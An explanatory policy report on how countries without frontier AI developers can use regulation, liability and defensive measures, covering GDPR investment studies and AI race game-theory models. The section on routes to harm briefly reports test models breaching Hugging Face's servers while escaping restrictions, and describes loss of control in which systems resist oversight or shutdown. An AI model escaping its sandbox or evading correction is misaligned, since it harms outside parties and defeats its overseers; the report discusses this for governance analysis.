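# Regulation, liability and defence as AI safety tools for countries that do not build the most advanced AI

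## The position of a country that does not build the most advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, are nearly all in the United States or China, but people use the models almost everywhere. A government in Ottawa, Seoul or Brussels that wants strict safety rules must therefore protect its population from systems built by companies that it "cannot license or tax" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). It can set conditions before harm occurs, make those responsible pay for harm afterwards, or harden its own hospitals, networks and laboratories so that an attack or accident does less damage.

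### What counts as the frontier

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a wider category, the general-purpose AI model, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The Act imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, but outsiders can estimate it even when a company publishes nothing about its model. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time, because as companies buy more chips, more models pass 10²⁶, including some that are no longer among the most advanced.

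A non-frontier country is a country, or the EU as a bloc, that hosts no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues check whether any developer headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold for frontier models by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. France and Canada are boundary cases because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but below that threshold.

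Mistral released a larger model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, but rough arithmetic suggests that France is still below 10²⁶ training operations. Mistral says the model has 1 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active at any one time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Mistral would therefore have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Leading models with published figures were trained on tens of trillions, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Later training by trial and feedback adds to the total, but probably not enough to close the gap.

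The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google, and Schwab and colleagues place the UK among the countries without a frontier developer. British ministers can summon DeepMind's managers more easily than French ministers can, but a company in California makes the final decisions.

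Much of the literature calls these countries "middle powers", a term from international relations that has no settled meaning. Some authors use it only for rich economies. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya and Nigeria, while *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, treats the EU as a separate case. The term "non-frontier country" covers all of them.

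### How far behind the others are

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count is based on a hand-picked list, so it is a better guide to the overall pattern than to the exact ratios between countries.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Both findings can be right, because a lead of a few percent in score may take months to close.

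A country that does not build the most advanced AI can evidently produce a model close to the best that anyone may download, but Europe's best model, Mistral Large 4, trails the best that American companies sell. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI systems that write and run code, it scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. The figures come from Mistral, which also puts its model level with China's GLM-5.3 on that test. In independent tests, a preview version was the best model from outside the United States and China but ranked behind open models from four Chinese companies, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks, which raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%.

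Computing power explains part of the gap. Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster, which one of its vice-presidents called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at around 5%. It expects European capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031 if most announced projects go ahead. Europe's share of the world total would still be slightly below 5%.

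The amount of AI computing power located in a country also overstates how much the country controls, because the data centres may belong to a large American company. Epoch AI estimates that five such companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Money follows the same pattern. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, venture investors put $258.7 billion into AI firms in 2025:

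| Where the AI firms are | Venture capital received, 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% |
| EU (27 countries) | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |

The five largest deals came to nearly $63 billion, about four times what all AI firms in the EU received together. Venture capital figures exclude what governments and listed companies spend on AI themselves, so the table is a poor measure of China's or Google's total spending.

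A country that does not build the most advanced AI depends on access that others can withdraw. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. CERRE calls middle powers "structurally constrained" because they face concentrated private power that is largely foreign. But they also have assets. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. CERRE also says that the market below the frontier models is more fragmented than policymakers tend to assume, and that private power in AI could disperse over time.

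### Three tools

Prior regulation means duties that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, reporting or licensing. A government that uses it must know in advance what to require and have some power over the company it regulates.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Its two main forms are negligence and strict liability. If an AI system deletes a clinic's patient records because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have found, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, but must pay under strict liability because its system caused the loss. Either rule gives a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. That incentive is weaker if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it is unable to pay or out of reach of the court that orders payment.

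Defensive measures reduce the damage AI can do without changing how anyone develops it. Examples are patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers don't unknowingly ship part of a pathogen. These measures don't need the developer's cooperation, and they work even against attackers whom courts never identify. Their weakness is that defenders have to guess which systems will be attacked, so they may leave some unprotected.

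The wording of a rule often determines which tool is needed to enforce it. Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a capability, such as helping to design a nerve agent, implies testing models before release. A ban on a use implies policing users, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Most existing bans therefore apply only after someone has misused a system.

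### Four routes from a foreign laboratory to harm at home

The most familiar route is a product sold in the country, such as a bank's loan assistant, a tutoring app or a chatbot on a teenager's phone. The government has the most leverage here because the seller has customers in the country, and often an office and a bank account. But inspecting the product may miss dangerous abilities, which arise when a developer trains the underlying model. Every product built on that model inherits them, though they may not show in any single application.

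Misuse is different because the person causing the harm does not have to live in the country or buy anything there. A fraudster or hacker may use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and which the developer can monitor or switch off for a given customer. They may instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists work in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders' warning time depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its appearing in one that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January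 2026.

The third route is internal deployment, in which developers use and test their own models before selling them, or without ever selling them. Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent that escapes its restrictions during a test can reach machines anywhere on the internet. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The owner of a breached machine may have no contract with the developer, and the owner's government may have no right to know that the test took place.

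The last route is large-scale loss of control. Schwab and colleagues define loss of control to include systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get round human oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. Unlike the escape of a single agent, loss of control on this scale could not be ended by switching off a machine. A country that had banned the model would suffer alongside the one that built it. No such event has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

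The table below sorts these routes by what each tool could do for a non-frontier country acting alone. The entries are starting assumptions, and several are disputed.

| Route of harm | Prior regulation | Liability | Defensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product sold in the country | Before: the government can make sale conditional on testing | After: the seller usually has assets or business within reach | Before: users can limit what the product may touch |
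| Misuse of a hosted or open-weight model from abroad | Before, if the developer also wants to sell in the country; not at all once an open-weight model is out | After, if the victim can find the culprit or hold the developer responsible | Before: patches and screening work whoever the attacker is |
| Agent escaping during internal deployment abroad | Not at all, unless conditions of sale can reach a developer's internal work | After, if the victim can trace the agent and collect from a foreign company | Before: well-defended systems are harder to enter |
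| Large-scale loss of control | Not at all, unless the rules change how the developer works worldwide | Not at all: the loss could exceed anything a company can pay | Before, but only in part: they may limit the damage |

The table lists defensive measures as "before" in every row, which overstates how well they work. Patching a hospital's network makes it safer against a thief with a downloaded model, but may do little against a system that finds new flaws faster than people can fix them. The table may understate the value of prior regulation. Regulation looks weakest on the two routes where a developer sells nothing, but those entries depend on whether a foreign company will change its conduct at home to keep its customers abroad.

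Companies have done that under other laws. When global firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, EU rules spread beyond the EU, which is called the Brussels effect. Firms may instead move an activity to a country with weaker rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If governments then weaken their rules one after another for fear of losing business or power to each other, the result is a race to the bottom.

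Supporters of strict rules say they protect people wherever a model was built, while opponents say they weaken careful countries and leave the decisions to careless ones. One sceptic is Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning*. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks that regulation by middle powers was always a marginal way to constrain frontier development and has become counterproductive, and that these countries would do better to govern how people deploy AI.

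## Estimating what strict rules cost a country in AI development

A government considering strict AI rules will hear that such rules make countries fall behind. It needs to know whether that is true, or whether countries that were behind for other reasons also tend to regulate more. If rules cause only a small part of the lag, weakening them will reduce protection and recover only that part. Most of the evidence comes from the EU, which has strict digital laws and few large technology companies.

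### The claim and its rivals

The argument that rules cause the lag is that compliance takes staff and money a company could have spent on research, and that uncertainty about what the law requires makes investors cautious. As a result, some founders never start a company and others start one abroad. Small firms suffer most, because a legal opinion costs a company with a thousand customers about as much as one with ten million.

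Causation may also run the other way, with a lack of technology companies leading to strict rules. A country with few such companies faces less lobbying against the rules, and foreign companies bear much of the cost. Anu Bradford points out in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the main targets of EU digital law so far have been large American companies.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the best-known official report on why the EU's economy has grown more slowly than America's, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). ANSA (2024) quotes him as saying of the EU's privacy law and AI Act, "we are killing our companies". In the report, he counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also criticises the AI Act for adding duties for models above a computing-power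 threshold that some leading models had already passed.

Regulation is only one of the causes Draghi lists, however. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he credits America's strength in AI mainly to its giant cloud companies, their partnerships with firms such as OpenAI, and its venture capital. The table sets out the main explanations for Europe's lag.

| Explanation | How it holds companies back | Evidence |
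|---|---|---|
| Capital markets | Start-ups struggle to raise large sums as they grow | The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds and the US 52% (Draghi) |
| Fragmented single market | A growing firm meets new languages, taxes and national laws at each border | In 2015 only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member state (Bradford) |
| Computing power | Smaller firms cannot afford to train the largest models | Training costs at the frontier grew two- to threefold a year for eight years (Draghi) |
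| Energy | Data centres and factories pay more for power | EU companies pay two to three times the American price for electricity (Draghi) |
| Talent | Top researchers work elsewhere | The EU has 3 of the 50 leading research institutions and the US has 21 (Draghi) |
| Bankruptcy law | Failure costs founders more, so fewer take risks | One of four main causes in Bradford's account |
| Digital regulation | Compliance costs money and deters investors | About 100 EU technology laws (Draghi) |

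These causes affect one another. Draghi argues that Europe has little venture capital partly because its companies have weaker growth prospects in a divided market and so need less finance. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe by Europeans between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 have since moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

Bradford denies that strict rules explain the gap. Her main evidence is that the EU regulated the digital economy lightly when Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, yet no comparable European company appeared. An EU directive of 2000 protected online platforms from liability for their users' content, much as American law did. Her argument is weaker for privacy, since the EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, whom she disputes, blame Europe's early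 privacy rules for holding its internet companies back.

Bradford also argues that companies would be worse off without EU laws, because they would face 27 sets of national rules. This is a good argument for common rules but not for strict ones, since a single lenient law would remove the same confusion. She concedes that it is hard to measure how much each cause contributes. She and Draghi agree that the divided market and shallow capital markets do great damage, but disagree about whether strict rules add to it. The best measurements of the effect of strictness come from privacy law.

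### What privacy law did to start-ups and apps

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data held on them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Because the law took effect in Europe and not in America, economists can compare the two places before and after May 2018.

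Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, did this with records of about 21,700 venture deals from July 2017 to September 2018. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the American change from the European one:

effect of the law = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

If weekly deals fell from 100 to 90 in the EU while they rose from 100 to 105 in the US, the estimated effect would be a loss of 15 deals a week. The method assumes that the EU would otherwise have followed the US trend. Jia and colleagues estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals by 17.6% and the money in an average deal by 39.6%, but they had data for only four months after the law took effect.

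The later version of the study, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, found 26.1% fewer monthly deals for European ventures relative to comparable American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. The fall was about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

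These percentages measure Europe's position relative to other places, not the amount of innovation the law destroyed. When an investor moves money from Berlin to Boston, the European figure falls and the American one rises, so the estimate counts the move twice. But American companies with European users had to obey the GDPR too, and any harm to them narrows the gap, which lowers the estimate.

Another weakness is that something else may have affected Europe's economy in 2018. In a newer study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison, between industries that rely on personal data and industries that do not, because a general slowdown in Europe would hurt both. In the data-heavy industries, they found a relative fall of 19.2% in deals with American investors and no European ones. American investors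 also led fewer deals. Start-ups may therefore lose more than cash, because a lead investor judges the company and brings in other backers.

The most dramatic result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In the paper's model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, *r*, is greater than the cost of building it, *C*₀. The GDPR raises the cost to *C*₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, so the developer launches only if *r* − Δ > *C*₁. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so some of those that developers abandon would have become popular.

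About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new ones fell by 47.2%. Janßen and colleagues calculate that in the long run the value users get from apps would fall by 32%. That figure doesn't include the value of users' extra privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the drop. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on such a scale. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar collapse, although the GDPR applied there too.

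The objection is serious, because Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps outside the law's reach, which they acknowledge are hard to find. Their survey of 650 German developers is harder to dismiss. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Although the survey missed developers who had left the business, it suggests that the GDPR did reduce the number of apps, but probably by much less than the headline figure.

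### How much of the gap rules could explain

The venture capital results are more reliable and allow a rough estimate. According to the OECD figures in the previous section, AI firms in the EU received $15.8 billion of venture capital in 2025, and American ones received $194 billion. If EU rules reduced the number of AI deals by 26.1%, as in the longer study of the GDPR, and didn't change the average deal size, EU firms would have received about $21.4 billion without those rules, which is still only about a ninth of the American total.

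The 2018 estimates imply a larger loss. If rules led to 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money in each, they would have halved investment. Removing them would then raise EU investment to about $32 billion, a sixth of the American figure.

Both calculations leave out effects that build up over time, which studies of the GDPR's first year cannot measure. A start-up that fails to raise money in 2018 cannot be a large AI company in 2025, and its staff cannot leave to found others. But these effects would have to be several times larger than the ones economists have measured for rules to explain most of the gap.

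### From privacy law to AI safety law

The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a two-person company with a fitness app. It also limits how such companies use the data they need to make money. A law on frontier models can be much narrower. If it applies only above a threshold of training computation, most start-ups will never have to obey it, and it need not restrict how they use data or advertise.

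Other AI rules are more like the GDPR. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, and those duties affect ordinary companies in many industries. The GDPR results are probably a better guide to the cost of these broad rules than to the cost of narrow rules on dangerous models. A government that wants protection against dangerous models can adopt the narrow rules without the broad ones.

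Even a narrow law could deter investors if they think it is harsh, whether or not it is. In World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation*, Philipp Hacker, a scholar of AI regulation, calls the AI Act "not particularly stringent" but says that many international investors treat it as an extra risk because of its bad press. Dan Shellard, a venture investor in Paris, says in the same article that the Act is just one more item on an investor's checklist. Neither gives figures. The GDPR's effect on deals was weaker in its second six months, which would fit with investors learning what the law meant in practice.

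Rules can also create business. The economist Michael Porter argued that strict standards push companies to redesign their products, with gains that can exceed the cost of compliance. Bradford gives the example of Apple, which began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue then rose, but much of that gain came at the expense of Meta, the owner of Facebook, which said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Jia and colleagues point to earlier research that found little connection in either direction between an industry's compliance costs and its patents.

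### Whether the dates fit

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect on 2 February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026.

Europe lagged in AI investment before any of these dates. In September 2024, Draghi put the EU's share of worldwide funding for AI start-ups at 6%, against 61% for the United States and 17% for China. In the OECD's figures for 2025, the EU's share is again 6%, against 75% for the United States and 5% for China. The two sources may define AI companies differently, so small changes between them mean little, but the figures show no sign of a collapse in Europe when the first duties arrived.

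The Act could still have done harm before it applied. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, so investors had years to react. With the GDPR, deals for companies that sell to consumers had already fallen before enforcement began, INFORMS reports. Across all ventures, however, the effect was much smaller after the GDPR's adoption in 2016 than after 2018, according to the published abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*.

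The AI Act therefore came too late to have caused Europe's lag, though it may have made the lag slightly worse. The dates do not rule out as a cause the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and limits the data that companies can use to train AI.

### China as a second test

China has had binding AI rules for longer than Europe, yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months. This suggests that binding rules don't always keep a country far behind.

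China's early rules mostly concern what AI systems tell the public:

| Rule | What companies must do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | Register algorithms that could influence public opinion, and report how they train and use them | Political control |
| Synthetic media (2022) | Label images, video and other content that AI has generated | Preventing deception, and control of information |
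| Generative AI (2023) | Make output reflect "socialist core values", and improve the quality and truthfulness of training data | Mostly political control, with some concern for accuracy |

The labels and data requirements have some value for safety in the everyday sense. But none of these three rules requires a developer to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public in China, so they don't cover its internal research.

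China's rules still cost money. In World Finance, Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, calls censorship "a big Achilles heel" for Chinese AI developers. She says it creates large hurdles for small companies and pushes others towards business customers. *Regulate or Compete?*, an early newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, described the rules as a sign that China would not put AI leadership above everything else. It also predicted that American limits on chip exports would keep China from training the next generation of models. Chinese developers have since come within months of the frontier despite the rules and the export limits.

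China therefore shows that a country can impose heavy duties on AI services and stay close behind the leader. It is weak evidence about how much frontier safety duties slow AI development, because its early rules contain hardly any. It also has a huge home market, generous public funding and far more computing power than most countries. Without its rules, or with unrestricted access to American chips, it might have caught up.

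### The price of frontier safety duties

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, estimated that compliance would cost developers that spend heavily on training about 1% of their development costs, according to World Finance.

Draghi expected that training a new frontier model might soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. One percent of those sums is $10 million and $100 million, which a company that can pay for a frontier model can afford. For comparison, Bradford cites an estimate that the 500 largest American companies spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the GDPR.

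The percentage rises quickly for smaller developers, because some of the cost is the same for every model. If evaluations, reports and security cost a fixed $10 million, they would add 1% to a $1 billion project but 10% to a $100 million one. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal to a country whose companies train medium-sized models, as Mistral does in France. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, Mistral's Large 4 model would exceed the AI Act's threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens, which is within the normal range for leading models.

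The extra cost of a law may also be lower than the total cost of complying with it. Hacker says the AI Act's rules for these models require only "a bare minimum of industry practices". If a developer already runs the tests a law requires, the law adds some paperwork and prevents the developer from skipping the tests when a competitor is about to release something better.

Delay may matter more than money. A review that holds back a release by one month takes away a seventh of a leading developer's seven-month lead. A country that does not build the most advanced AI has no such lead to lose, but its hospitals and companies may get a new model a month later than their American competitors, or may never get it if the developer decides the market is too small to justify the work. Bradford mentions a related worry, that developers might retrain their systems for Europe on less data and sell a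 worse version there.

### What a government can infer about its own case

A broad law on the use of data or AI would probably lose a country some investment. The GDPR results suggest that venture deals could fall by a fifth to a quarter relative to the United States in the first year, and by more among young companies, but they provide little evidence about effects a decade later. No comparable measurement exists for a narrow law that applies only to frontier developers. The direct cost to local companies should be small, since none of them trains frontier models, and slower access to foreign models is the greater concern.

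A country without large investors, cheap power or many advanced chips will probably remain behind even if it weakens its rules. Most countries have no binding law on frontier models, yet they have no frontier developers. Lenient rules might still attract some smaller AI companies from stricter neighbours, and that can be worth a lot to a small economy.

The European evidence also needs adjusting before it is applied to a single country, since South Korea and Canada don't have 27 national markets to unite. But if Canada writes a rule that exists nowhere else, a Canadian start-up may need one product for home and another for export, the same problem that differing national laws create inside the EU. Adopting a standard that companies already follow elsewhere should cost less than inventing an equally strict one.

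A government can also prepare to measure the effect of its own law. Before the law takes effect, officials can record how much money AI companies raise, how many start up or move abroad, and how long foreign models take to become available in the country. Afterwards, they can compare companies the law covers with similar companies it doesn't cover, both at home and in a country without the law. They should look at the first six months separately, because the early shock may fade. If investment falls just as much in companies the law doesn't cover, the cause is probably something else.

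## Whether one country's restraint makes the world safer

Strict rules may fail to protect anyone, even if they do little harm to the country that adopts them. If a careful country slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the most powerful AI systems will come from the careless one. People make this argument mainly about the United States and China, and it applies less clearly to a country that hosts no frontier developer.

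### The race argument as a game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and then reject the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing assume that someone can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate every other country. They also assume that their country's security depends on who wins, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

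Under these assumptions, two countries face the choices below. The numbers only rank the results for each country, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Country A gets more by racing whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It leaves out two facts that matter for AI: a country can be more or less careful while it races, and a disaster that one country causes can harm both.

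### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model that includes both facts. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

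A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

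*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with *μ*, because a team gains less from cutting corners when differences in skill are large.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing safety slightly below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better only when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose safety up to that level without being overtaken, and the level rises with its lead.

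The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
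| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

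A government that started its own frontier programme would add a team. In the first column, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, even though it is no more reckless than the others. The effect of a newcomer is probably smaller than this, because the model gives all teams the same chance of being the most capable, and a country starting far behind would put less pressure on the leaders.

### Luck and rivals that are behind

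In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives the leading state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, but 73% when *m* is 10. Races with a high *m* are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chances of winning. States have less reason to cut safety early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

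Luck also affects whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that. A law that makes developers publish what their models can do might therefore reduce competition or intensify it.

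Their historical cases illustrate the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The authors picked these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

A country that is behind in a technology race may still avoid taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which players learn more about a technology over time and can wait until they know how to use it safely. In the model, a trailing country that is weak or only moderately hostile leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. The danger comes from a rival that is very hostile and fairly close behind.

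### When a pause pays

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. That assumption favours racing, and many people would reject it if the disaster could be human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption and concludes that a pause can be in a country's own interest.

In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically important work, or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for each state. The table gives the values of *C* above which pausing is better for a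 state whose rival is equally capable.

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

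If both governments in the first row think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, each would pause when sure the other would, but would race when it expected the other to race. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to cheat on a pause it trusts the other to keep. Better ways of checking what the other side is doing could be enough to stop the race.

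An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leading state has an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike, and *C* is 3, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader would pause even if its rival raced. The rival would race even if the leader paused, because it is unlikely to win any other way.

The result depends on optimistic assumptions about pausing. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real moratorium might last for decades and leave everyone without superintelligence, which would make pausing less attractive. The states also play the game only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

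Much also depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues believe governments' estimates are rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) write that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

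### Spending a lead on safety

An example shows why some people think careful actors must stay ahead. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a rival that takes no precautions, and the first superintelligent system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built without precautions. Each month the leader spends on safety lowers that risk by 2 percentage points and delays its system by a month. Assume for now that only the first system matters.

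| Months the leader spends on safety | Who finishes first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader | 20% |
| 4 | Leader | 12% |
| 7 | Leader | 6% |
| 9 | Rival | 20% |

Seven months of care removes most of the risk, but nine months removes none of it because the careless rival finishes first. A developer only three months ahead could reduce the risk to 16% by spending two months on care.

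In practice the leader does not know exactly how far ahead it is. Suppose the lead might be only four months. The leader could spend three months on precautions, which gives a risk of 14%, or spend seven, betting that the lead is longer. Seven months is the better choice unless the chance of a short lead is above 57%. Even a leader that is unsure of its position should therefore often use most of the lead it believes it has.

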